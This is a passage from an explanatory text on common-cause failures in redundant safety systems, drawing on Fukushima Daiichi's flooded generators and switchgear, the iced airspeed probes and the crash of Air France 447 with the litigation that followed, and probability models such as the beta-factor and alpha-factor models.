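The argument about the times was correct, and TEPCO revised its estimate of when the second wave reached the site to 3:36. Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, then examined the switchboards and published the results in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014). Inspectors opened the cabinets of 1A's switchboard and found no burns or broken parts. Insulation tests showed no short circuit in the main bars. The nearest seismic stations had recorded only weak aftershocks at the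 time of the failure, and 1A had run normally for about 50 minutes after the main shock.

The inspectors also found a way water could have opened the generator's breaker. An electrical contact that could trigger it was about 0.7 meters above the floor, and the water had left a mark at about 1 meter. The inspectors submerged a model of the terminals in seawater from off Fukushima and confirmed that current flowed across the gap. The commission had mistaken another cabinet for 1B's switchboard. The real one was farther from the entrance, behind a lavatory and other structures, and its corresponding contacts were higher, which explains why 1A failed first.

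The cabinets are better evidence than the timing, which is inconclusive on its own. The recorder at Unit 1 stored one reading a minute, so it shows only that 1A lost its connection between 3:35:59 and 3:36:59. The regulator estimated that water reached the area around the turbine building between 3:36:24 and 3:36:41. These times are consistent with the flood causing the loss, but they don't establish that the water arrived first.

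TEPCO's 2017 study extended the analysis to Units 2, 3 and 5. It compared the length of the water's likely path to each piece of equipment with the time the equipment failed. Seawater pumps on the shore failed first, and equipment farther along the path generally failed later. TEPCO stood to benefit from this result, but its conclusion agrees with the regulator's, and the IAEA also attributes the loss of the generators to the tsunami.

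The study is more interesting for how many different ways it found for a generator to stop:

- **2A** probably stopped because the tsunami disabled the pump that supplied its cooling water, and a protective device then shut the generator down.
- **2B** lost its connection through a short circuit in the switchgear.
- **3A** may have drawn seawater into its cylinders through an air intake on the side facing the sea.
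- **3B, 5A and 5B** stopped after either their cooling pumps failed or water reached their control panels. At Unit 5 it came through cable ducts and never entered the generator rooms.

The generators did not all share one vulnerable part. Raising the air intake on 3A, for instance, might have gained less than a minute, because 3B had a higher intake and stopped about 50 seconds later.

### The tsunami estimates before 2011

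When TEPCO applied to build Daiichi in the 1960s, it based the tsunami design on the highest water level that a nearby port had recorded, 3.122 meters. The wave had crossed the Pacific from an earthquake in Chile in 1960. This was still the plant's licensing basis in March 2011, according to the IAEA. (INPO gives the design basis as 5.7 meters, but that was a later estimate.)

Using historical records was normal practice at the time, but the records covered only a few hundred years and included no very large earthquake in the deep-sea trench off Fukushima. Engineers took this as a reason not to expect one, though the records could equally have been too short to include one.

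TEPCO increased its estimate of tsunami height to 5.7 meters in 2002 and 6.1 meters in 2009, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Each time, it responded by raising seawater pumps or their motors. The 2002 calculation simulated 145 tsunamis, none of which started in the trench off Fukushima.

Three trial calculations went beyond the standard method, and all three pointed to much larger waves:

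- In 2006 TEPCO presented a probabilistic estimate that a tsunami would exceed 10 meters at the site once in 100,000 to one million years. It did not regard this as the actual frequency.
- In 2008 it assumed that an earthquake like one that had struck farther north in 1896 could also happen off Fukushima, as a government research body had proposed. The water reached 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site and 9.3 meters at the pumps for Units 1 to 4.
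- Another calculation used a proposed model of the Jogan earthquake of the year 869, which geologists knew from sand and mud that its tsunami had left inland. It gave 8.7 to 9.2 meters.

TEPCO asked the Society of Civil Engineers in 2009 to review which earthquakes the method should include, and set up an internal working group on tsunamis in August 2010. It built no interim protection. Its reasons were that nobody had recorded such an earthquake off Fukushima, that other utilities used the same standard method, that a government disaster council had declined to include this source, and that the Jogan evidence needed more work. The regulator did not ask for a reassessment, and by Japanese accounts it had no power to impose a new design basis on an existing plant. This inaction reflected a belief, common in Japan's nuclear industry and government, that the plants were already robust enough.

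TEPCO's doubts about the 15.7-meter figure were reasonable in 2008. The Jogan deposits, for example, turned up in two of five boreholes near TEPCO's plants and didn't match the model well. But the lower figures make its decision to wait harder to defend. TEPCO had protected the seawater pumps against waves of about 6 meters, and ten of the 13 generators relied on seawater for cooling. A 9-meter wave would have stayed below the main buildings but could still have disabled those ten. TEPCO could have recognized this shared weakness without accepting the 15.7-meter figure.

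### Three plants that kept some power

The same tsunami struck three other nuclear plants on this coast, and none of them melted down. One off-site line survived at Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant in the area, and one at Onagawa, about 120 kilometers north of Daiichi. Tokai Daini, to the south, lost the grid, but two of its three diesel generators kept running. The IAEA's figures show how differently the four sites were placed:

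| Plant | Ground level (m) | Original tsunami estimate (m) | Highest adopted estimate before 2011 (m) | 2011 tsunami (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 10 or 13 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 13.1 |
| Fukushima Daini | 12 | 3.1 to 3.7 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Tokai Daini | 8.9 | None | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Onagawa | 14.8 | 2 to 3 | 13.6 | 13.8 |

(The wave heights are for the shoreline. Water ran up to 15.5 meters at Daiichi and 14.5 at Daini. Tokai Daini's ground level has a different zero point from its wave heights.)

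Onagawa's first tsunami estimate was even lower than Daiichi's, but Onagawa's owner built the plant on ground almost 15 meters high, which left a margin of about one meter in the 2011 tsunami. The high ground protected every backup, including any that nobody had specifically considered.

In 2007 the prefecture where Tokai Daini is located published a tsunami scenario for disaster planning. The plant's owner then recalculated its own estimate and built a 7-meter wall around the seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami exceeded the plant's 2002 estimate of 4.9 meters but not the recalculated one. TEPCO ran the same scenario for Daiichi, got 4.7 meters, and concluded that it needed to do nothing.

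Much of Daini's better outcome was luck. The fault broke in several places, producing several sets of waves, and TEPCO's later simulations suggest that some of the wave peaks arrived together at Daiichi but not at Daini. TEPCO had also made buildings at Daini more watertight after 2002, which may have helped, though its tsunami estimates for the two plants were similarly low.

### Watertight rooms, high ground and mobile power

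Plant owners have since added several kinds of protection. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another of its plants, TEPCO has installed watertight doors and sealed the holes where pipes and cables pass through walls. It keeps air-cooled generator trucks on high ground and has put extra DC supplies on upper floors. These measures address the failures of 2011. The new power supplies have their own distribution equipment on high ground, so flooded switchgear should not stop a working generator from supplying power, as it did with 2B.

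Unit 1 at Daiichi had a protective door at its large equipment entrance, but workers had opened it that day for scheduled work and left it open when they evacuated after the earthquake. The tsunami broke through the shutter behind the door and poured in beside the switchboards. The earthquake had caused both the tsunami and the evacuation of the people who would have closed the door. Any barrier that someone has to close has this problem if the warning and the evacuation come at the same time.

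The main response in the United States is FLEX, a program the industry developed to meet an order the NRC issued in March 2012. Each plant keeps portable pumps and generators on site, with a spare set beyond what its reactors need, and stores them where they should survive the local hazards. Each plant also has connection points for this equipment in more than one place. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold more equipment and can deliver it within about a day.

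The connection points matter most, because the generators that reached Daiichi were of little use without them. FLEX also avoids the need to predict which event will knock out the installed power. But it shifts some of the common-cause risk to delivery, because portable equipment needs clear roads and drivers, and one disaster can take away both. Daiichi had three fire engines that could pump water into a reactor. The tsunami damaged one, and earthquake damage to a road stopped another from reaching Units 1 to 4. An oil tank blocked one road for the third, and a security gate that would not open without power blocked the other. The depots help because they are hundreds of miles from most plants, while equipment stored on site is exposed to the same weather and earthquakes as the plant.

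Most of these defenses also depend on an estimate of the hazard. TEPCO expects a tsunami at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to reach at most 8.3 meters, on a site 12 meters high. If that estimate is far too low, the doors and seals will face conditions they weren't designed for, although the trucks on high ground would probably stay dry. Estimates can be wrong because of misconduct as well as honest error. In September 2026 the president of Chubu Electric Power, Japan's third-largest utility, said that he and the chairperson would resign over manipulated earthquake data for two reactors, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

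### The courts on foreseeability

In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen in a shareholder suit over the Fukushima disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on June 6, 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The shareholders had argued that measures such as placing emergency power on higher ground could have prevented the disaster. The defense replied that the risk was unpredictable and the studies cited were not credible, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

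Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the ruling "logically flawed". He said that nobody can predict earthquakes or tsunamis even now, so by the court's reasoning nobody could ever be liable for neglecting safety (IMPO, *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court. Kawai overstates the point, because a court could still find a disaster foreseeable if the warning were better supported. But he is right that foreseeability is a poor test of whether a plant is safe. A burst pipe can also flood a basement, so there is reason to move a switchboard out of one even without a forecast of the next tsunami.

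The Supreme Court also found the government not liable in June 2022, ruling on four class actions summarized in *News Watch*, a publication of the Japanese antinuclear group CNIC. Lower courts have followed. On September 2, 2026, the Osaka District Court rejected a claim against the state by 221 evacuees but ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about 90 million yen, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026). The plaintiffs said they would appeal. In October, Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported another compensation ruling against the company. Such awards do not depend on foreseeability, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accident damage whether or not it was at fault.

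The Osaka court cleared the state because it found that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident. That depends on what the regulator would have required. A seawall built to the wrong height might well have failed. But if the regulator had required the switchboards for generators 2B and 4B to be kept dry, workers would probably have had a live power supply on site that first evening instead of having to wait for trucks.

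## Investigation reports: the iced pitot probes of Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009, with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Less than four hours later, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, all three of its airspeed probes iced up within about four seconds of each other. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later. Unlike the cables at Browns Ferry and the switchgear at Fukushima, the probes suffered no lasting damage, and their readings agreed again after about a minute.

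Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, 3,900 meters down, and raised the flight recorders the next month. France's air accident agency, the BEA, used the recordings to time events to fractions of a second. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) is the main source on the crash.

### How a pitot probe measures speed

A pitot probe is a small tube that points into the airflow. Air rams into the open end and raises the pressure inside, while other sensors on the fuselage measure the pressure of the surrounding air. The difference between the two pressures grows roughly with the square of the aircraft's speed, so a computer can calculate the speed from it.

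Pilots fly by calibrated airspeed, which at high altitude is much lower than true airspeed because thin air exerts less pressure in the probe. BEA gives the example of an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet at 0.8 times the speed of sound. Its true airspeed is 461 knots, and a clear probe gives a calibrated reading of 272 knots. If ice obstructs the probe until the computer calculates only 0.3 times the speed of sound, the reading drops to 97 knots. The measured pressure difference has fallen to about an eighth of its correct value, since (97/272)² is about 0.13.

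Other readings also go wrong, because the computer uses the speed to calculate them. In BEA's example, the displayed altitude drops by about 300 feet, the displayed outside temperature rises from −54°C to −31°C, and the displayed wind changes from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind. So a pilot who checks a doubtful airspeed against these readings will find them wrong too.

The A330 has a captain's probe, a first officer's probe and a standby probe, and each feeds its own computer. BEA describes these as three systems that function "independently of each other". The probe heaters also have separate controllers. BEA's description is accurate for the wiring, because a fault in one computer would not have disturbed the other two. A separate standby instrument in the cockpit bypasses the computers, but it takes its air from the standby probe, so it does not provide a fourth measurement.

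The three probes on flight 447 were all the same model, made by the French company Thales, and all three were in the same cloud.

### How ice crystals block a heated probe

The heaters run throughout the flight, and drain holes let melted water out of the tube. The designers were mainly concerned with supercooled water, droplets that stay liquid below the freezing point and freeze when they hit something. Ice crystals instead bounce off the outside of the aircraft, so no ice builds up on the nose of the probe, but some enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drains can clear the water, they pile up inside and the sensor no longer receives the full pressure.

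When the concentration of crystals drops, the heater melts the ice and the reading returns to normal, generally within a minute or two. An inspector would therefore find nothing wrong with such a probe before or after the flight. The BEA found no malfunction in the heater controllers of flight 447.

### Voting among three airspeeds

The A330's flight control computers receive all three speeds and choose one value to act on. BEA describes the rules:

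1. If the three readings roughly agree, the computers use the middle one.
2. If one reading differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining two.
3. If those two then differ too much from each other, the computers reject both and switch to a control mode with fewer automatic protections.
4. Separately, if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, they switch to the same reduced mode.

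Suppose that the correct reading is about 272 knots. The readings in this table are made up to illustrate the rules:

| Case | Readings (knots) | What the computers do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ice | 273, 272, 271 | Take the middle value | 272, correct |
| One probe blocked | 273, 271, 97 | Reject 97 and average the others | 272, correct |
| Two blocked gradually and equally | 272, 97, 95 | Reject 272 and average the others | 96, badly wrong |
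| Two blocked by different amounts | 272, 180, 97 | Reject one reading, then the other two because they disagree | No usable speed |
| Two blocked within a second | 272, 97, 95 | Detect a sudden fall in the middle value | Reduced control mode |

If one probe is blocked, voting works as intended, and the pilots may not notice anything. If two are blocked, the odd reading out is the correct one, and the computers can accept a wrong speed. BEA studied 13 earlier incidents in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. In seven of them the crew switched an autopilot back on during the event, and in two of those seven the autopilot was relying on two speeds that agreed but were both wrong.

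The 30-knot rule exists because Airbus had foreseen that several probes might ice up together, and BEA describes this monitoring as designed to detect that. The designers dealt with this common cause by returning control of the aircraft to the pilots.

On flight 447, the first officer's airspeed reading began to fall at about 2:10:04 am (Universal Time), and the captain's followed almost at once. By 2:10:05 the autopilot had disconnected and the flight controls had changed mode. The standby airspeed reading fell at 2:10:07, and the automatic thrust control disconnected within a few seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes aviation safety, said the electronics were "reacting as designed" when they rejected the air data.

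### From the autopilot to the stall

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Lift then falls as the angle increases, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In the A330's normal control mode, the computers limit the angle, so the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick all the way back. The reduced mode removes this protection and leaves only a warning.

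The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes earlier to rest, and two copilots were flying. The one in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and rapidly lost speed. BEA called his inputs abrupt and excessive, and could not determine why he kept the nose up. He may have been trying to regain height, because the icing had just made his altitude display drop by about 330 feet.

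The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He then read out messages from the warning display, which listed the consequences of the failure, such as the loss of automatic thrust and flight protections. No message showed that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to fear flying too fast.

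He told his colleague several times to descend, and the nose came down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. He also switched the right-hand display to the standby probe's computer. The first officer's probe was about to recover and the standby probe was still iced, so the switch prolonged the false reading on the flying pilot's display. He had several sources, but they helped him little because nothing on the warning display showed which one to use.

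The ice also interfered with the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot toward a target path. The bars disappear if fewer than two sources of air data are valid, and reappear on their own when two agree. During the climb they came back with new target climb rates, first 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. When the continuous stall warning began at 2:10:51, the bars were indicating a slight nose-up correction. BEA thought the pilot had probably followed them.

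He applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. The captain returned at 2:11:42. None of the three men ever mentioned a stall. Both main displays showed valid airspeeds again about a minute after the first probe iced up, but the stall soon made those readings invalid.

### The 60-knot rule for the stall warning

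The angle-of-attack sensors should have been a diverse backup to the airspeed probes, because they do not use pitot pressure and BEA reports no icing problem with them. But the stall warning used airspeed in two ways, so bad readings from the probes could affect it too.

The stall warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on how close the aircraft is to the speed of sound. In cruise the threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the actual angle, but at low speed it is much higher. When ice made the aircraft appear to be flying slowly, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle. The first stall warnings sounded for about a second and then for less than half a second, and the copilot in the left seat asked, "What is that?" BEA concluded that the jump in the threshold had probably cut these warnings off. With correct speeds, the second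 warning would have lasted about two seconds longer, and another would have followed.

A cutoff also tied the stall warning to airspeed. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle reliably.

They had not allowed for an aircraft falling with its nose so high that the probes could no longer measure the airflow properly. As the angle passed 40 degrees, the measured speeds dropped below the cutoff. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, just as the captain came back. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose and the speeds became valid, and stopped when he raised it. At least twice, he responded to a renewed warning by pulling back.

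The ice had cleared by then, so the 60-knot rule did not cause the stall. BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain arrived, but the intermittent alarm made the situation harder for him to understand. The dependence on airspeed also resembles the problem with the indicator lamps at Browns Ferry, since a reviewer who compared only the sensors would have judged the two systems separate.

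### What the icing tests covered

European rules required manufacturers to show that their probes worked in the icing conditions defined by a standard called Appendix C. The standard covered only supercooled water, in two kinds of cloud. One reaches up to 22,000 feet and down to −30°C, and the other, which holds more water, reaches up to 30,000 feet and down to −40°C. Flight 447 was flying 5,000 feet above the higher altitude limit, among ice crystals, which the standard did not cover.

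Airbus had known about the gap since at least 1995, when it began writing its own stricter specification. The specification called for 26 tests, 10 for Appendix C and 16 for other conditions such as ice crystals, crystals mixed with water, and rain. For the Appendix C tests, Airbus doubled the amount of water as a safety margin, on top of an allowance for the way air flows around the fuselage. Testers also ran the heaters at reduced voltage. Three of the probe models certified for the A330, including the one on flight 447, met the full specification.

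But no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition that a crew might meet. If a tunnel was too slow, for example, engineers added water so that the probe received as much as it would at full speed. Nobody knew exactly which conditions to reproduce, either. Scientists were still studying the size and density of ice crystals above 30,000 feet, and Airbus assumed a crystal diameter of one millimeter in its tests.

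The same tests set the design basis for all three probes, so a cloud beyond those limits could block them all at once. A third probe of the same kind added protection against a broken heater or an insect in a tube, but very little against such a cloud.

### Sixteen incidents before the crash

The first A330s carried a probe from the American company Goodrich. Airlines reported fluctuating or missing airspeeds, most likely caused by ice crystals or water. In August 2001, the French regulator ordered them to replace the probe by the end of 2003 with either a newer Goodrich model or the Thales model that flight 447 later carried.

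Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents during cruise in which water or ice may have blocked at least two probes. Nine of these happened in 2008 and three in early 2009. The stall warning sounded briefly in six.

Airbus rated a sudden drop in several airspeed readings as "major", the second of four levels, below "critical" and "catastrophic". It assumed that crews had a procedure for the problem and were trained in it. After each incident, Airbus concluded that the systems had worked as designed and kept the rating. Under that rating, it did not have to notify the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which took over responsibility from the French regulator in 2003. Until September 2008, EASA knew of only one such case on the A330 and A340.

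That month the French regulator forwarded a letter from the head of the airline Air Caraïbes. Two of its A330s had lost their airspeed readings, and he had decided to fit a newer Thales probe to the whole fleet. The regulator asked whether EASA would make the change compulsory. In December Airbus presented 17 cases from 2003 to 2008 and could not explain why more than half had come in the last year. On March 30, 2009, nine weeks before the crash, EASA wrote that the rating remained "major" and that the situation did not justify compulsory replacement. It asked Airbus for an annual report on the trend.

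A different decision might not have prevented the accident. Thales had developed the newer probe to cope with heavy rain at low altitude. In September 2007 Airbus told airlines that the probe also performed better in severe icing, but it removed that statement in November 2008. In Thales's tests in February 2009, the newer model performed better in ice, but the tests covered only the conditions that the company's wind tunnel could produce. Replacing the probes would also still have left each aircraft with three identical ones.

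The "major" rating is harder to defend, because it relied on a procedure that crews were not using. Under the procedure, pilots disconnect the automatic systems, then set a known pitch and thrust, which together give a safe speed without an airspeed reading. In the 13 incidents that BEA studied, neither the flight data nor the crews' accounts showed anyone applying it. Four of the crews did not recognize that their airspeed readings were unreliable. They came through safely anyway, mostly by holding a normal cruise attitude or descending.

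Airbus and the regulators saw no serious departures from the flight path and concluded that the procedure was controlling the risk. People often misread near misses this way. The sixteen safe outcomes were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because even if one in six such events ended in a crash, 16 in a row would still end safely about 5% of the time.

### How far the icing explains the crash

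BEA's simulation of the aircraft without the pilot's inputs is the strongest evidence against blaming the probes. In the simulation, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The turbulence was light. In most earlier incidents, altitude stayed within about 1,000 feet except where the crew chose to descend. So the ice did not put the aircraft into a stall, and a crew that kept the wings level and the nose near its cruise position would probably have survived.

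But the pilots of flight 447 were less unusual than this suggests. In November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose reached 13 degrees. Unlike the crew of flight 447, they pushed forward hard when the stall warning sounded. The warning also sounded in nine of the 13 incidents, and many crews doubted it. BEA judged that other crews could well have ignored the first warning, as the crew of flight 447 did.

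The copilots were also a redundant pair, since either could have taken over and lowered the nose. But they relied on the same misleading displays and had much the same training. All three pilots had practiced unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the 2008–2009 training season, but at low altitude, in a scenario that produced no warning messages and little surprise. The two copilots had practiced stalls only at low altitude. Both therefore had the same gap in their training when the probes iced over.

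Older accidents that BEA reviewed show that false air data can also mislead crews on other aircraft. In 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 had not switched on the probe heaters. As the probes iced up, the indicated speed rose, and the crew mistook the stall warning for the shaking of an aircraft flying too fast. They raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. In 1996 maintenance workers left adhesive tape over the static pressure sensors of an Aeroperú Boeing 757. The pilots asked the air traffic controller for their altitude, but the controller's figure came from the aircraft's own equipment, so it was not an independent check and was wrong too. The 757 hit the sea off Lima.

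The icing seems to have been necessary for the crash of flight 447 but not enough to cause it. The autopilot would have kept flying the plane if the probes had not iced over. Once they did, safety depended on two startled pilots, and the ice had also removed the stall protection and corrupted much of the information they needed. A risk analyst should therefore not have counted the crew as an independent last layer.

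### Mixed probes and new icing rules

In August 2009 EASA ordered airlines with Thales probes on their A330s and A340s to fit Goodrich probes in at least two of the three positions. Any remaining Thales probe had to be of the newer type. This introduced only limited diversity, because with three probes and two makers, one maker always supplies the majority. The two Goodrich probes would outvote a Thales probe that iced up, but they would also outvote an accurate one if a design flaw affected them both.

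The order therefore depended on the Goodrich model being better in ice crystals as well as different. Both makers had tested their probes against the same Airbus specification, so mixing them offered no assurance in a cloud that neither probe could handle.

Regulators later changed the tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted rules in November 2014 that require airspeed probes on new airliner designs to work in ice crystals and in mixtures of crystals and water, and EASA added similar requirements in 2015. These rules raise the icing limit that all the probes share but do not make the probes independent, and they depend on the accuracy of the measurements of high clouds used to write them. BEA's 41 recommendations went well beyond the probes, to matters such as pilot training, simulators and cockpit design.

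### The manslaughter trials

A French investigating judge charged Air France and Airbus with involuntary manslaughter in March 2011. The trial began only in 2022, partly because it took so long to recover the wreckage, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). In April 2023 the court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed the acquittal, although they had asked for the charges to be dropped.

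On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the causal chain in which the pilots acted, and that each company could have helped avoid the disaster by recognizing how serious the failure was. Lawyers for the families had argued that both companies knew about the probes, yet the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude.

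Madec's point about the chain fits BEA's evidence better than the acquittal does. The pilots' mistakes followed from a failure that Airbus knew about, and the defense against it was a procedure that crews were not applying. "Solely" goes further than the investigation supports, since BEA's list of causes includes the crew's control inputs and their failure to recognize the stall. (BEA does not assign blame, so the two bodies were answering different questions.)

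Both companies deny criminal liability and said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus objected that the conviction contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the 2023 judgment. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

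## Probability models of backups that fail together

Investigators could establish that three probes iced up together on flight 447, but not how often engineers should expect the same of other sets of probes. That takes a probability model, and every such model starts from the same rule as the pump example, written here for any two components, A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(B given A) is the chance that B fails on a demand if A does. An analyst who assumes independence replaces it with P(B).

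Two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands could fail together anywhere from never to once in 100 demands, depending on P(B given A), the probability that the second fails when the first does. If they never fail on the same demand, P(B given A) is 0. If they fail independently, it is 1 in 100, and both fail once in 10,000 demands. If they always fail together, it is 1, and the second pump adds no protection.

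### The beta-factor model

Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, proposed a simple model now called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from shared causes that disable every copy, and that the remaining 1 − β occur independently.

Suppose that records for pairs of pumps list 90 occasions when only one pump failed and 5 when a shared cause disabled both. Each shared event counts as two pump failures, so 10 of the 100 failures had a shared cause and β is 0.1.

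Now take n copies that each fail with probability q, in a system that works as long as one copy works. All n fail independently with probability (1−β)ⁿqⁿ, and a shared cause disables them all with probability βq. The system therefore fails with a probability of about

(1−β)ⁿqⁿ + βq

(The sum slightly overcounts, because both things could happen at once, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.) With q = 0.01, the formula gives these failures per million demands:

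| β | One pump | Two pumps | Three pumps | Four pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 198 | 101 | 100.01 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,081 | 1,000.7 | 1,000.01 |

The bottom row matches the pump room that floods on one demand in a thousand. Adding pumps cannot reduce the failure rate below βq, which is 1,000 per million in that row. The third pump prevents about 80 failures per million demands, and the fourth prevents less than one.

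Even at β = 0.01, where shared causes account for only one pump failure in 100, a pair of pumps fails about twice as often as it would if failures were independent, and a set of four fails 10,000 times as often.

β can also mislead because it is a fraction of all pump failures, so it can rise when the pumps improve. If the manufacturer halves the failures that affect only one pump at a time and does nothing about the flood, q falls from 0.01 to 0.0055 and β rises from 0.1 to about 0.18, but the floor, βq, stays at 1,000 per million. Engineers comparing two systems should therefore look at βq and not at β alone.

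Fleming's model was the first that risk analysts applied to common-cause failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) gives practical reasons for its popularity. Analysts can usually find a component's total failure rate in general databases. They can estimate β without knowing how many times the component worked, which plants rarely record. The estimates also do not seem to vary much, even between very different kinds of component.

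### Partial failures and the alpha-factor model

A shared cause doesn't always disable every copy. A technician may miscalibrate two of three sensors, and at Fukushima Daiichi, 12 generators started and one kept running through the flood. The beta-factor model can't represent such partial failures because it assumes that a shared cause disables every copy. According to the NRC's procedures, its results are in some cases only slightly too pessimistic for groups of up to three or four components, and generally too pessimistic for larger groups.

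In the alpha-factor model, analysts sort failure events by how many components failed. In a group of three, α₁ is the fraction of events in which exactly one component failed, α₂ the fraction with exactly two, and α₃ the fraction with all three. Risk assessments of commercial nuclear plants mostly use this model and the closely related Multiple Greek Letter model, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. The Multiple Greek Letter model keeps β and adds parameters such as the chance that a cause which has disabled two components also disables a third.

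In an invented example, groups of three pumps have had 100 failure events. One pump failed in 95 of them, two in 3 and all three in 2, so the alphas are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. That makes 107 pump failures (95 + 6 + 6). Twelve of these occurred in events where more than one pump failed, so β is about 0.11, but only six occurred in events where all three failed. If each pump fails once in 100 demands, the beta-factor model predicts that all three will fail together about 1,120 times per million demands, while the alpha-factor model predicts about 570.

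The simpler beta-factor model errs on the safe side here only because one working pump is enough. If the plant needs two of the three pumps, the system fails when any two are lost. The beta-factor model then predicts about 1,360 failures per million demands, fewer than the alpha-factor model's prediction of about 1,640. The airspeed voting on flight 447 also required two good readings out of three.

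The extra detail requires more data. The fractions also depend on the size of the group, so analysts cannot simply reuse figures from groups of three for a group of four. Ma and colleagues describe a newer version with separate alphas for five categories of causes, including design, human error and environment. In their general estimates, before they add data on a particular type of component, the alphas for environmental causes are about two to three times higher than those for all causes combined. An inspector assessing a problem with heat or debris would therefore underestimate the danger by using the overall figure. But dividing the records by cause leaves less data for each estimate. For now, Ma and colleagues prefer alphas calculated separately for each type of component, such as pumps, valves and generators.

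### Shocks that strike every copy

Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, began with the events that do the damage. He supposed that shocks such as earthquakes and explosions arrive at random, at a constant average rate λ, and that each one destroys every copy. The chance of getting through a period t without a shock is then e^(−λt). To survive the period, the system has to escape both the shocks and the chance failures of its own components:

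R(t) = R_chance(t) × e^(−λt)

Here R(t) is the probability that the system survives, and R_chance(t) is the probability that it would survive without shocks. Adding copies can raise R_chance(t) toward 1 but not above it, so the system's reliability can never exceed e^(−λt). The beta-factor model has the same limit.

He illustrated it with a reactor's protection channels, using rates that an earlier analyst, Epler, had assumed. Each channel fails by chance 0.1 times a year, a shared failure occurs 0.01 times a year, and operators test the channels every tenth of a year. Between tests, the probability of a shared failure is about one in 1,000. The probability that every channel fails by chance is one in 10,000 with two channels, one in a million with three, and one in 100 million with four. A shared failure is therefore ten times as likely as two channels both failing by chance, and 100,000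 times as likely as four all failing by chance.

Regular testing is part of the reason shared failures dominate. A channel that breaks unnoticed stays broken until the next test, so chance failures accumulate in untested channels. With Epler's rates, operators would have to leave a pair untested for about a year before chance failures became as likely as a shared one. Apostolakis concluded that once shared failures dominate, engineers should work on preventing them instead of adding channels.

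Quick repairs also make shared shocks harder to ignore. In one of his examples, a system needs two of its three components to work, and each component fails about once in a million hours and takes about 100 hours to repair. An analyst could leave shared shocks out of the calculation only if they were at least 10,000 times rarer than a component's own failures. That means at most one shock every ten billion hours, which is over a million years, and no plant has records that could confirm such a rate.

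The rate λ is the frequency of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that such an event is severe enough to destroy every copy. Historical records may help engineers estimate how often earthquakes occur, but engineers can't change that frequency. They can lower the chance that an event destroys every copy, for instance by separating the components, though this chance is harder to estimate.

Many real shocks disable only some of the copies. In the binomial failure rate model, which the NRC's procedures also describe, a shock gives each copy the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. With p = 0.5 and four copies, all four fail in one shock out of 16 on average. Because the original model assumed this independence for every shock, it tended to underestimate how often many components fail together in highly redundant systems, so analysts added "lethal" shocks that disable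 every copy.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

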